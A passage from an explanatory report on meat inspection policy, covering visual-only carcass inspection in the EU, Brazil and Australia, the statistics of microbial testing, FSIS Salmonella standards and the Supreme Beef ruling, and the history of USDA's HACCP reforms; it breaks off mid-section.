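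*Commission Regulation (EU) No 219/2014* put the advice into law from June 1, 2014. It introduced visual-only inspection, in which inspectors do not routinely touch or cut the carcass. They still look at the head, the organs, the linings of the chest and belly, and certain lymph nodes.

The official veterinarian must inspect more closely if there are signs of a possible risk to people or animals. These can come from the farm's paperwork, the condition of the live pigs, a check on animal welfare, something visible after slaughter, or other data about the farm. If the paperwork for a batch reports lung disease, for example, the veterinarian may feel the lungs, cut into them and open the airways. EFSA advised doing this extra work away from the slaughter line, where it is less likely to spread bacteria, but the Commission did not adopt that advice.

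The European Commission (2019) later made a similar rule for cattle, sheep, goats and horses, requiring the official veterinarian to add touching and cutting to the inspection when there are signs of risk.

### Trials in Italy and Brazil

Italy tested visual-only inspection in 2013, before the European rule. Ghidini and colleagues had their contracted veterinarians inspect more than 231,000 pigs by sight in three northern slaughterhouses. Their records differed from those of the official veterinarians, who touched and cut the carcasses, but much of the difference reflects training and classification.

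The official veterinarians recorded liver inflammation in 16.9 percent of pigs and the visual-only group in 14.4 percent. This fits the idea that feeling a liver helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The visual-only group recorded feces or bile on 3.0 percent of carcasses, against 1.8 percent for the official veterinarians. Ghidini and colleagues suggested that inspectors who spent part of their few seconds cutting had too little time left to look at the whole carcass. If so, visual-only inspection has an advantage unrelated to spreading bacteria, which the trial did not measure.

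The result may not apply to the rest of Italy. The pigs were heavy animals raised on closely controlled farms for products such as Parma ham. *Opinion on a proposal of modernization of pig meat inspection*, from Italy's national food safety committee (CNSA), noted that low-volume plants handle roughly a third of Italian production and a greater variety of pigs. The committee also found it hard to assemble usable data on the farms.

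The Brazilian trial by Cavalheiro and colleagues measured bacteria. In November 2020, a plant that slaughtered 7,500 pigs a day used traditional inspection for one week and a newer system for another. Under the newer system, inspectors examined heads and carcasses by sight alone, but still felt the lungs and liver and cut the heart. The researchers swabbed 400 square centimeters of skin on each of 195 carcasses after the final wash and tested the samples for Salmonella and two general indicators of hygiene.

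Cavalheiro and colleagues reported average counts as logarithms without giving the base. The averages make sense only as natural logarithms, so the table converts them that way. With the usual base of 10, the typical total count under traditional inspection would be about 40,000 per square centimeter, but 67 percent of the samples were at or below 250.

| | Traditional inspection | Newer system |
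|---|---|---|
| Typical total bacteria per cm² | 100 | 33 |
| Typical Enterobacteriaceae (gut bacteria and their relatives) per cm² | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Carcasses with Salmonella | 4 of 100 | 5 of 95 |

The counts fell to about a third and a quarter of their former levels. If the same averages were read as base-10 logarithms, they would suggest 13-fold and 27-fold falls.

It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the change in touching and cutting. Under the newer system, workers also removed the head whole, which EFSA had separately recommended to keep bacteria in the pig's mouth and tonsils off the carcass. Staff had also just been trained in the new procedures. The two systems ran in different weeks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of inspection from anything else that differed between those weeks. The difference in Enterobacteriaceae was significant at the first and last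 sampling times of the day but not at the two in between, although a difference caused by cutting should appear all day.

The trial was too small to show whether the newer system changed the rate of Salmonella. With about 100 carcasses in each group, it could easily have missed a halving or doubling. Three of the five positives under the newer system came on a day when a gutting machine was out of adjustment. Cavalheiro and colleagues pointed out that the rate would have been 2.1 percent without them. But a machine can go out of adjustment under either system, so excluding those positives would bias the comparison. They also recommended comparing Salmonella results from all Brazilian slaughterhouses before and after the change, which would be a much better test.

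A 2018 Brazilian regulation requires federally inspected pig slaughterhouses to adopt the newer system by 2028. It applies only to pigs from registered indoor farms and excludes breeding animals and pigs kept outdoors because they may carry parasites such as the pork tapeworm.

### Australia's 2023 standard

Australian regulators first allowed visual-only inspection of pigs as an alternative to the national standard. WA Health's *Australian Standard Alternative Equivalent Procedure* (2019) set out the approved procedures and cited the 2002 Australian trial and the European experience. The revised standard, in force since July 1, 2023, made visual-only inspection the routine method. Australian Pork Limited (2024), an industry body, described the approval as covering all commercial pigs, including old breeding animals and pigs raised outdoors, which Brazil excluded.

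For cattle, sheep and goats, the standard reduced touching and cutting but kept more of both than it did for pigs. Inspectors still feel the lungs, liver, kidneys and tongue for deep abscesses. They cut cattle hearts, mainly to look for hydatids, cysts formed by a dog tapeworm. Inspectors who touch or cut a suspect pig must clean their hands and equipment properly afterwards. This cleaning is practical when only a few carcasses need it, and it addresses part of the problem of spreading bacteria that led to the reform.

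### What visual-only inspection can miss

The most serious objection to inspecting by sight alone concerns tuberculosis. EFSA's panel on animal health and welfare warned that in early cases, where the disease affects only one or a few organs, inspectors who only look would be much less likely to find it or would miss it entirely. The panel gave the same warning about the pork tapeworm. It expected little difference for diseases that typically affect several organs.

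A missed case of tuberculosis delays the discovery of an infected herd. Suppose a farm sends one pig with early tuberculosis to slaughter each week, and inspectors detect the disease in half of such pigs by cutting but in only 1 in 20 by looking. They would find the first case after an average of 2 weeks if they cut and 20 weeks if they only looked, and the disease could spread on the farm in the meantime.

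Supporters of visual-only inspection reply that inspectors can still touch and cut suspect animals. Australian pig farms commonly send animals to the same slaughterhouse every week, so inspectors can use findings from recent batches to decide which farms to watch. This works well for a disease that leaves a visible sign or has already shown up on the farm, but badly for the first cases of early tuberculosis, when nothing about the pig or the farm's history raises suspicion. Those cases have to be found in other ways, such as by testing live animals. A country that is free of tuberculosis and tests for its return can reasonably accept missing them at slaughter, but one where the disease is spreading in pigs should not.

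Slaughterhouses also produce data on how farms treat their animals and on diseases that don't affect people. The EFSA panel called inspection a key part of monitoring pig health but said governments made far too little use of the data. Inspectors can see much of the evidence about welfare, including bitten tails and broken bones, without touching the carcass. In Australia, the pig and sheep industries have been developing ways to report findings back to farmers, which could improve animal health more than making extra cuts whose results nobody uses.

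Exporters worry about abandoning traditional inspection because some importing countries require it. Cavalheiro and colleagues listed trade agreements among the most common barriers to reform in Europe, along with cost, resistance from inspectors and poor information from farms. They presented their own trial partly as a way to reassure buyers of Brazilian pork, which is exported to more than 100 countries.

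Australia notified the World Trade Organization of its new standard, and its government and industry have worked to persuade trading partners that the new methods protect consumers equally well. Australia exports about 10 percent of its pork but 67 percent of its beef and veal, so if importers rejected the methods, it would matter far more for cattle. Importers' reluctance is a commercial obstacle and isn't evidence about whether the meat is safe, but a plant may keep cutting carcasses solely to satisfy them.

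### Who does the inspecting

Ending routine touching and cutting does not require a change in who inspects the meat. The European Commission ended both for pigs but left inspection to the official veterinarian, who also decides when more than a visual check is needed. A companion regulation let official auxiliaries, who assist the veterinarian, help pick out abnormal animals before slaughter. The Australian review also examined whether company workers could take over detecting pleurisy, but that was a separate proposal with its own evidence.

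Someone who cuts into an infected lymph node contaminates the next carcass whether they work for the government or the plant. Moving the work to company staff would therefore not reduce this contamination if they kept making the same cuts.

Visual-only inspection can make it easier to employ fewer inspectors. Countries that adopted the newer systems reported equal or smaller workloads, according to Cavalheiro and colleagues. A government could instead keep the same inspectors and use any time saved to let them look at each carcass for longer, which might help them find more of the fecal contamination that the Italian official veterinarians seem to have missed.

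## What process control and microbial testing can and cannot show

The critics also argue that companies can reduce the bacteria on meat by controlling how they produce it, and that laboratory tests can show whether they have succeeded. American companies have probably cut the share of raw chickens that carry Salmonella, but no step in a slaughterhouse reliably removes it. Tests can identify a badly run plant within a few months, but they can't show that an individual bird is free of Salmonella, and regulators have had trouble acting on the results.

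### Keeping bacteria off and killing them

A worker can cut off a bruise at the end of the line, but bacteria spread between carcasses and multiply if the meat warms up. It therefore makes sense to intervene earlier, which is the purpose of a HACCP plan.

Prevention is much easier when the company also has a step that kills microbes that got through, as canners do. By long-standing convention, canners heat low-acid foods enough to kill all but about one in a trillion of the spores that cause botulism. Cooking works similarly. If a chicken carries 1,000 Salmonella cells and the company cooks it enough to kill all but one in ten million, about one such bird in 10,000 would come out with a surviving cell.

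A company that sells raw chicken can reduce contamination only by rinsing, chilling and working cleanly. Suppose a bird carries 1,000 cells and a rinse removes 90 percent of them, leaving 100. Two more equally effective steps would leave an average of one cell per bird. If the survivors were scattered at random, about 63 percent of birds would still carry at least one. In the 1996 rule, FSIS accepted that no available technology, with the possible exception of irradiation, could ensure that raw meat carried no pathogens.

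Bacteria, usually Listeria living in the plant, can contaminate meat after cooking, so FSIS tests cooked meat too. From January 2027, inspectors nationwide will also swab surfaces in plants that make ready-to-eat products, according to Mondaq's *FSIS Announces Nationwide Expansion Of Listeria Environmental Sampling At Ready-to-Eat Establishments*. Companies must hold a finished product until they receive any test result that could show it is adulterated. This is practical for cooked meat, where positives are unusual. A company that held raw chicken until it tested free of Salmonella would be holding a large part of its output.

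The figures for chicken suggest that process control has helped. Surveys found Salmonella on 35 percent of birds in 1982–84, 20 percent in the national survey that FSIS used for the 1996 rule, and 5 percent after chilling in 2007–08. The first fall came before FSIS required HACCP plans, and the second came after, when many plants were also using antimicrobial treatments. The surveys used different methods, and antimicrobial left on a bird can get into the sample and hide some of the Salmonella. No group of plants was exempt from the rule for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the fall the rule caused.

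Fewer contaminated carcasses may not have meant fewer sick people. At the start of 2026, according to Food Safety Magazine, the consumer advocate Michael Hansen said that Salmonella infections from poultry had "increased steadily over the past decade". He was arguing for stricter limits, but his claim is compatible with the carcass figures, because a survey that records only whether a bird carries any Salmonella does not measure how many cells it carries or how dangerous the strain is. Many people also eat ground chicken, for which the 1996 rule put the national Salmonella rate at 44.6 percent.

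### Testing a batch, a line or a plant

A company or a government can use the same laboratory test for different decisions. In *lot testing*, the result determines whether a batch of meat may be sold. In *process testing*, a company regularly tests a few carcasses to check whether its line is working properly, and no single result determines what happens to any meat. In *compliance testing*, the government tests samples from a plant over weeks or months and compares the total with a performance standard, which limits the measured result but lets the company choose how to meet it.

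Lot testing is what most people probably imagine when they hear that meat "is tested". Its weakness is arithmetic. Let p be the share of units in the lot that are contaminated, and let n be the number of units picked at random for testing. The chance that one tested unit is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of finding any contamination is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

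If a pathogen is on 0.1 percent of units, testing a sample of 60 has about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.999^60) of detecting it. Beef companies commonly cut 60 pieces from a lot of trimmings to test for E. coli O157:H7. The formula assumes a large lot and a test that makes no errors.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance of finding it with 60 samples | With 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
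|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

A negative test for a rare pathogen is weak evidence that a lot of meat is clean. Suppose one lot in ten is contaminated, 0.1 percent of samples from a contaminated lot would test positive, and the other lots are clean. If 60 samples are tested from each lot, 9.5 percent of the lots that pass are contaminated, compared with 10 percent of all lots.

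When a pathogen is common, even a small sample will usually include it. If 20 percent of chickens carry Salmonella, a sample of 10 birds has an 89 percent chance of including a carrier, so a rule that rejected every lot with a positive test would reject most raw chicken. Mixing meat from several birds also raises the chance of including a carrier, which helps explain why ground chicken is so often contaminated. At the same 20 percent rate, a portion made from three birds has a 49 percent chance of containing meat from at least one carrier.

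In 1996, FSIS said that routinely sorting raw products by testing them was "impractical at this time." It made an exception for E. coli O157:H7 in ground beef, where it treated any amount as adulteration because so few cells can make someone ill. A positive test for this strain takes dangerous meat off the market, but a negative one doesn't show that the lot is clean.

Tests also make mistakes. In 2024, FSIS decided to treat raw breaded stuffed chicken, which looks cooked, as adulterated above a low level of Salmonella. In December 2025, the agency postponed its sampling again because the available methods had produced false positives, especially at low levels of contamination, according to Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026). When violations are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most positives wrong. If 100 of 10,000 portions are over the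 limit, and a test catches all of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, 198 of its 298 positives are wrong.

### The companies' E. coli tests

In 1995, FSIS proposed that every slaughter plant test one sample a day for Salmonella. Meatpackers objected that Salmonella was too rare in beef to be informative and that a plant killing two animals a day would pay as much as one killing thousands. Other commenters objected that one sample a day was far too few for a big plant. An expert panel at an FSIS conference preferred counts of generic E. coli, because it is more common than Salmonella, survives and grows in similar conditions, and is easier and safer for a plant to test for. FSIS ended up requiring companies to test for E. coli to check their processes, while the agency would test for Salmonella to enforce a standard.

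The rule required companies to test one carcass in every 300 cattle, 1,000 pigs, 3,000 turkeys or 22,000 chickens. FSIS picked these rates so that the very largest plants would complete at least 13 tests a day. A plant killing 100,000 chickens a day would do four or five tests daily and need about three days to reach 13. The smallest plants could do 13 tests a year, in the summer, when foodborne illness peaks. They made up 81 percent of the plants that slaughtered cattle but only 1.5 percent of production.

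The company judges its last 13 test results against two limits. For chickens, these were 100 and 1,000 E. coli per milliliter of rinse liquid. A plant falls short if any result is over 1,000 or more than 3 are over 100. FSIS set the limits from its national surveys, so that roughly the worst 20 percent of American production would exceed the lower limit and the worst 2 percent the upper. It intended a plant with one result in five over the lower limit to pass that part of the test 80 percent of the time, although the binomial formula gives about 75 percent. Because the last 13 results are judged again after every test, such a plant is bound to fail eventually. FSIS called the limits guidelines, and a failure led to closer inspection but not automatically to a penalty.

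When the agency reanalyzed its survey data, it found large differences between plants. The share of carcasses with detectable E. coli ranged from 2.2 to 97.1 percent among plants that slaughtered pigs, from 0 to 45.2 percent among those that slaughtered cows and bulls, and from 0 to 27.1 percent among those that slaughtered steers and heifers. Applied to the old data, the limits would have flagged 11 of the 31 pig plants at least a fifth of the time, but only 2 of the 30 steer and heifer plants. These results are good evidence for microbial testing, because it distinguished between plants that had all passed the same kind of visual inspection by government inspectors.

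E. coli counts are still only an indicator. FSIS acknowledged that carcasses can have many E. coli and no pathogens, or pathogens and few E. coli. Brito and colleagues' comparison of soiled and clean chickens showed the same mismatch.

The test results also come too late to control a line while it is running. FSIS said the window could help a company judge whether its process had been under control. Keeping it under control would take quicker and probably more frequent checks at the critical control points, such as temperature readings at the chiller.

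### The government's Salmonella standard

FSIS set its Salmonella limit at the average contamination rate in its national surveys. It then chose how many positives to allow in a set of samples so that a plant exactly at the limit would pass about 80 percent of the time. The last column below applies the binomial formula to a plant with twice the permitted rate.

| Product | Permitted rate | Positives allowed | Chance of passing at twice the rate |
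|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 1 of 82 | 51% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 5 of 53 | 17% |
| Pigs | 8.7% | 6 of 55 | 14% |
| Broilers | 20.0% | 12 of 51 | 1% |

The Salmonella standard works well for chicken but badly for cattle. A beef plant with double the national Salmonella rate has an even chance of passing, because Salmonella is so rare on steers that 82 samples contain hardly any positives.

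For broilers, the chance that a plant passes is the chance of finding between 0 and 12 positives among 51 birds. If p is the share of its birds that carry Salmonella, and C(51, k) is the number of ways to choose k birds from 51, this is:

Chance of passing = sum, for k from 0 to 12, of C(51, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(51 − k)

A plant that failed usually faced a second set of tests. If it failed again, it had to revise its HACCP plan. After a third failure, FSIS would suspend inspection, which in effect closes a plant because it can't sell meat without the federal mark. The table assumes that the plant changes nothing between sets of tests.

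| Birds carrying Salmonella | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 79% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 48% | 14% |
| 30% | 20% | 52% |
| 40% | 1% | 97% |

A plant at the limit passes about four times in five, and a plant at 30 percent, one and a half times the permitted rate, passes about one time in five. Under the three-failure rule, FSIS is very unlikely to suspend a plant at the limit because of bad luck, but a plant at 30 percent has nearly an even chance of avoiding suspension.

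Some commenters wanted plants at the limit to pass 90 percent of the time. FSIS refused, because a more lenient test would catch fewer bad plants and give companies less reason to do better than the limit. That is a fair argument, since an agency with a fixed number of samples can fail fewer acceptable plants only by passing more bad ones.

A pass shows only that a plant is probably no worse than the national average of the mid-1990s. FSIS usually took about one sample a day, so in a plant killing 100,000 birds a day, a set of 51 samples would represent about 5.1 million birds. If 20 percent carry Salmonella, the plant ships about a million contaminated birds during the testing and will probably pass. FSIS did not use the standard to decide whether to release any batch, and it said that there was no scientific basis for calculating a safe rate.

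Microbial testing is a way to judge a process, but it cannot replace a check on each carcass. A diseased bird is very unlikely to be among the 51 sampled, and even if it were, the laboratory would test it for Salmonella, not for disease.

### Who chooses the controls and keeps the records

Critics of the 1996 system also object that it relies on trusting the company. The company writes the hazard analysis, picks the critical control points and sets the limits. Its employee or agent takes the E. coli samples, and it keeps the results for a year for inspectors who ask to see them. A company with a HACCP plan could choose a different sampling rate unless FSIS told it in writing that the rate was inadequate. A company that picks an easy control point can follow its plan perfectly and still ship heavily contaminated meat.

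FSIS wrote that the HACCP rules "are not self-enforcing" and that its mandate did not permit it to assume that a company's system worked, so government staff, not the companies, would take the Salmonella samples. The agency let companies choose their own controls partly because it thought that uniform instructions held back new technology. A slaughterhouse with 20 employees also has different weak points from one with 2,000. The meat industry had made a similar argument about costs, and a company knows its own machines better than a visiting official does.

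Plants have wide freedom to choose, though. While planning its later poultry proposal, FSIS was still considering whether plants had to treat Salmonella arriving on live birds as a hazard in their HACCP plans. In 2026, the agency offered benefits to poultry plants that adopted a proven critical control point for Salmonella, which suggests that some plants still lacked one 30 years after the rule.

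Government records can be wrong too. FSIS reported in its *Constituent Update* of February 13, 2026, that more than 4,000 samples from June and July 2025 had never made it from its laboratory system into its main database. About 1,100 came from routine poultry testing, and their absence distorted the Salmonella categories that FSIS assigns to plants. The agency found the mistake and reissued the categories. An outsider would have found it much harder to spot the same mistake in a company's files.

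If companies control the plans and most of the records, a lot depends on the one result that the government measures itself. In 2001, a court took away most of the government's power to act on that result.

### Supreme Beef v. USDA

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef grinder, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998, and FSIS began testing its product that November against the 7.5 percent standard. The company failed three sets of tests. FSIS then gave it until October 25, 1999 to show that its controls were adequate. Supreme Beef promised to reach the standard within 180 days but did not say specifically how, according to the lower court's opinion, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*. FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued on the day they were due to leave.

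Supreme Beef argued that the Salmonella was already in the meat when it arrived. USDA inspectors had passed that meat at the slaughterhouses that supplied the company. The Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory* reported that Supreme Beef's own plant was clean by all indications, and that even USDA agreed. Animal People's *USDA can't close dirty meatpackers, court rules* reported that the National Meat Association, a trade group that joined the case, said the same thing could happen to any grinder because "there is nothing a grinder could do to remove it".

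The district court struck down the regulation, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed in December 2001 in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). The appeals court objected to FSIS's declaration in the 1996 rule that a third failure "constitutes failure to maintain sanitary conditions". The 1906 Act lets the government act against meat that is prepared, packed or held under insanitary conditions. The judges held that this power did not extend to "characteristics of the raw materials" that existed before the meat was prepared, packed or held, as CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) quoted them. It also mattered that Salmonella, unlike E. coli O157:H7, did not count as an adulterant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests*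 (2001), because cooks are expected to kill it.

A commenter had raised this objection in 1995, calling FSIS's "sanitation theory" legally flawed, and the agency had answered that it had ample authority. After the ruling, FSIS could still suspend a plant for breaking the sanitation or HACCP rules, but not for failing the Salmonella standard alone. Senator Tom Harkin responded with a bill, which Congress did not pass. According to Frontline, J. Patrick Boyle of the American Meat Institute, another trade group, called the bill an attempt to legislate "what science and the judicial system do not support".

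The industry had a point that a test result at the end of the line reflects both the contamination birds arrive with and how the plant changes it. Suppose that 60 percent of the birds arriving at one plant carry Salmonella and 30 percent of those leaving do, while at another plant 10 percent arrive with it and 15 percent leave with it. The first plant halves the share of birds carrying Salmonella but fails the broiler standard four times in five, while the second raises that share and nearly always passes.

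This is a reason not to call the first plant dirty, but people who eat the chicken would still be better off buying from the second. The grinder's argument is also weaker than it sounds. In the 1996 rule, FSIS suggested that grinders write limits on Salmonella into their contracts with suppliers. A grinder that could lose its inspectors would have had a strong reason to demand those limits, which would have put pressure on slaughterhouses. The ruling removed much of that pressure, whether or not it read the statute correctly.

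### The poultry limits FSIS proposed and withdrew

In August 2024, FSIS proposed to get around the problem by judging the product itself. Its "Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products" would have banned the sale of some raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, and ground and similarly processed chicken and turkey as adulterated. According to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*, the criteria were a Salmonella level of 10 colony-forming units (roughly, live cells) per gram and the presence of the most dangerous serotypes (varieties of Salmonella that laboratories can tell apart).

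Counting cells avoids one difficulty with lot testing, which is that a rule against any Salmonella would have condemned a large share of raw chicken. A limit on cell counts would have removed only the most contaminated chicken, but chicken under the limit could still have made people ill. At 9 cells per gram, a pound (454 grams) of ground chicken would hold about 4,000 Salmonella, and people have fallen ill after eating fewer than a thousand. Sampling could also easily have missed heavily contaminated packages, because they are rare.

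By January 2025, FSIS had received 7,089 comments on its proposed *Salmonella* framework for raw poultry products, most of them from organized letter-writing campaigns and 1,415 of them unique, according to Food Safety Tech's *USDA FSIS Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*. On April 25, 2025, under a new administration, the agency withdrew the proposal, saying it wanted more time to assess its approach (FSIS, 2025). *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025), published by the National Chicken Council, which represents the industry, reported that the issues drawing the most comment included the agency's legal authority to set limits on final products and the levels and serotypes it had chosen.

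The legal question was real, since a court had already ruled that Salmonella was not an adulterant in beef. More data could narrow the scientific questions about levels and serotypes, but neither those questions nor the legal one makes the existing standard more effective.

### The 2026 pilot

FSIS says it still takes up to five samples a month from each poultry plant and sorts plants into categories by their results over a moving 52-week window. In January 2026, the agency held a public meeting on what to do next. Mindy Brashears, the USDA official in charge of food safety, spoke against uniform solutions and said that government sampling could not capture the whole problem, according to Food Safety Magazine. Consumer advocates at the time were asking for the limits that FSIS had withdrawn.

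On June 26, 2026, FSIS announced a voluntary pilot. A poultry plant can join by adding a validated critical control point for Salmonella to its HACCP plan, or by *biomapping*, which means measuring Salmonella at several points along the line to see where levels rise and fall. To validate a control point, the company needs scientific support for the treatment and proof that it works in that plant, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* of July 10, 2026. Companies that biomap must count the Salmonella at each point, and can ask FSIS to let them take fewer of the carcass samples it otherwise requires before and after chilling.

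A company can answer the question raised in Supreme Beef by biomapping, or measuring Salmonella on arriving birds and again after each step. The results show how much its own line adds and removes. The operators of the plant in the example above would learn that its Salmonella rate rises from 10 percent on arrival to 15 percent at shipping, and so could an inspector who read the results.

Under the pilot, FSIS also plans to count its own test results over a window that starts at 13 weeks and grows to a maximum of 52, according to NCC Washington Report's *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026). A company that fixes a problem would no longer carry its old results for a year, and a decline in standards would show sooner. But fewer samples make the results noisier. At five samples a month, 13 weeks gives about 15 samples and a year about 60. If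 a plant's true rate of Salmonella were 10 percent, its measured rate would be 20 percent or more about 18 percent of the time with 15 samples, and 1.5 percent of the time with 60. With 15 samples, it would also have a 21 percent chance of showing no Salmonella.

Marler, a lawyer who represents food poisoning victims, dismissed the pilot in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*: "This one measures. It does not decide." He is right that it sets no limit on the Salmonella a company may sell, and plants with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. The agency has said that the data could inform future rules, but by early October 2026 it had not proposed a replacement for the limits it withdrew.

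## How USDA reformers turned the finding into policy

In 1976, consultants hired by USDA's inspection agency to make inspection cheaper proposed that companies control hazards while government inspectors check their work. Controlling bacteria became the main argument for this system much later, and USDA imposed it on the whole industry only after contaminated hamburgers had killed four people in the winter of 1992–93.

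### Looking for cheaper inspection

Inspectors' workload grew quickly in the 1970s. Plants automated and sped up, and companies made almost four times as much processed meat and poultry (sausages, soups, frozen dinners) in 1976 as in 1946. Some states also handed their inspection programs over to the federal government while funding for inspection was falling nationwide.

According to the background to FSIS's 1995 proposal, the agency hired the management consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton in September 1976 to find less costly methods that would protect consumers equally well. The consultants recommended that companies run quality-control systems and take over some of the inspectors' responsibilities, while inspectors verified the results. This was step 5 of the argument in nearly its final form, nine years before the first Academy report. The consultants also recommended microbiological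 criteria for finished products and chlorine in the water that chills poultry, so they were considering bacteria as well as costs.

Hardly anyone welcomed the study. Consumer groups and some of the agency's staff saw the change of roles as the government abdicating its responsibility. Companies expected the change to raise their costs and prices. The agency adopted only some of the recommendations.

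USDA did try quality control in processing plants, which make products from carcasses that have already passed inspection. Inspectors there had always watched the production line instead of examining each item, so the department had more room to experiment. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, had recommended such a program in December 1977 so that the department could match the frequency of inspection to each plant's needs. Under Total Quality Control, a voluntary program that began in 1980, a company monitored its own production under a plan the department had approved. The inspector relied on the company's records and supplemented them with observations in the plant. In many plants this took less of the inspector's time, but the law still required "continuous" inspection, so an inspector had to visit at least once a day.

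The agency had meanwhile published its own report, *A Strengthened Meat and Poultry Inspection Program* (1978). The report made the argument in step 3 that, because animals were healthier, little of the carcass examination was still needed to protect health. It also described traditional poultry inspection as "severely stressed" because fast lines forced inspectors to work well above their most effective speed.

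These two findings suggest different remedies. If inspectors are too rushed to do a useful job, the government can slow the lines or hire more people, but if the job does little for health, the government can give some of the work to others. The agency was short of money, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the second remedy, although it acknowledged that carcass inspection still caught defects that consumers wanted kept out of their food.

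### The streamlined systems

Between 1980 and 1986, FSIS introduced streamlined inspection in high-speed poultry plants. Company employees took over finding and trimming defects that affected a bird's quality but not its safety, and FSIS staff supervised them. The agency reasoned that because companies increasingly sold chicken under brand names, they would trim carefully to protect their reputations.

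That is plausible for bruises, which a shopper can see and blame on the brand. It doesn't work for Salmonella, because a person who falls ill rarely knows which meal caused it. FSIS was not relying on brands to control Salmonella, but no part of the streamlined systems was designed to control it either. The systems moved quality work to companies and left Salmonella contamination roughly unchanged.

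Critics called the change a pretext for deregulation, and the agency's next two attempts failed. In 1986, Congress allowed FSIS to vary how often it inspected processing plants according to risk. FSIS proposed a way to do this but withdrew the proposal after consumer groups and some employees opposed it and companies questioned how it would work in practice. The authority expired in 1992. Congress also ordered FSIS to stop testing the streamlined cattle system at its five pilot plants, although, by the agency's account, the Institute of Medicine committee had found the system at least as effective as traditional inspection.

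Part of the problem was that few people trusted the agency's reasons. Union representatives and consumer groups told GAO that FSIS had never clearly shown how the changes would benefit public health. They thought the changes were meant to help companies by cutting inspection and speeding up the lines. FSIS later gave this suspicion some support when it wrote in its 1995 history that the "driving force" behind its changes since the 1970s had been the need to keep up with the industry's expansion and productivity gains.

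### GAO's case for a different system

In March 1993, John Harman, GAO's director for food and agriculture issues, told two House subcommittees that hiring more inspectors would not solve the problem. His testimony, *Building a Scientific, Risk-Based Meat and Poultry Inspection System* (1993), reported GAO's calculation that examining the 6.6 billion birds slaughtered in fiscal year 1991 at about two seconds each took more than 1,700 inspectors. Giving the overstretched inspectors four seconds per bird would take another 1,700 but would not help them detect bacteria.

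Harman also described one unnamed plant that had begun testing its equipment for bacteria after cleaning. Laboratory tests found high levels on some surfaces that FSIS inspectors had passed as clean, and the managers changed their cleaning procedures. The 1987 Academy committee had seen some value in the inspectors' morning check that equipment was visibly clean, but that kind of check had missed the bacteria at this plant.

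The rest of the testimony was about how the agency spent its money. FSIS estimated that it spent half its resources on quality, economic matters and other work unrelated to safety. Its inspectors had to be present whenever a plant slaughtered cattle, while the FDA inspected plants that handled venison, buffalo or rabbit about once every three years. GAO rightly presented this as an inconsistency, but the comparison doesn't show which frequency was wrong.

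GAO wanted FSIS to study alternatives, including thoroughly examining a sample of carcasses instead of looking quickly at each one. Harman accepted that some animals, such as old dairy cows, might still need individual examination, but he was less certain about the young, healthy animals that made up most of the slaughter. FSIS could not adopt sampling unless Congress changed the law, and GAO advised the agency to ask for the change.

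### The hamburger outbreak

By the time Harman testified, an outbreak of food poisoning had drawn public attention to meat safety. On January 13, 1993, a doctor in Washington State reported a cluster of children with hemolytic uremic syndrome, which can destroy the kidneys. State and federal investigators compared people who had fallen ill with people who had not, and within days they suspected hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. Patients' samples contained E. coli O157:H7. Four people died, and FSIS counted more than 500 others who fell ill.

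FSIS concluded that inspectors had done what the system required, but the system did not require anyone to reduce pathogens in raw meat before it left the plant. Grinding could then spread bacteria from one contaminated piece through a large batch.

The outbreak is strong evidence that a carcass can pass inspection and still be deadly, but weaker evidence for any particular way of replacing inspection by sight, touch and smell. The restaurants had cooked the patties below the 155°F that Washington State required, and some below the 140°F that the FDA then recommended, so better cooking could have prevented many of the illnesses. No one could tell whether a HACCP plan at the slaughterhouse would have kept the bacteria out of the meat. Reformers could fairly reply that because one careless cook can kill a child, meat needs a safeguard before it reaches the kitchen.

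USDA first expanded the existing system, announcing that it would hire 160 more inspectors. GAO thought this might restore some public confidence but would not address the underlying problem. USDA also announced a two-track plan to improve the existing system immediately and replace it over the longer term. By early 1994, according to GAO, the first track had grown to 81 projects, and FSIS expected to have the new system in place by 2000. H. Russell Cross, then head of FSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that the agency could not "just abruptly stop operating our current inspection system" even though it needed improvement.

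### Michael Taylor's argument

Michael Taylor, a lawyer, took over FSIS on August 15, 1994. He had been the FDA's deputy commissioner for policy and had helped develop a HACCP program for seafood, according to Delmont (1994), in *Assorted News Briefs*. Six weeks later, in his first big speech as head of the agency, he told the American Meat Institute's convention in San Francisco that FSIS would treat raw ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7 as adulterated and would start testing for it.

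Salvage and Aylward reported in *Taylor Gives Attendees Something to Talk About* that the Institute and other groups sued. The groups argued that the bacteria harmed only people who cooked their meat improperly. *Pathogen Reduction Through "HACCP" Systems* (Schuller, 1998) reports that a federal court in Texas rejected this argument. The judge noted that many Americans consider a rare or medium hamburger properly cooked, and that eating one could be fatal.

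In an interview for Pew Charitable Trusts' *Meat and Poultry Safety Regulations Should Reflect Latest Science* (2019), Taylor recalled that before 1994 the agency had not held its inspectors or the companies responsible for pathogens in raw products, because it expected consumers to kill the pathogens by cooking. More broadly, he wanted to establish what he called "accountability for prevention".

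FSIS set out the reasoning in its 1995 proposal:

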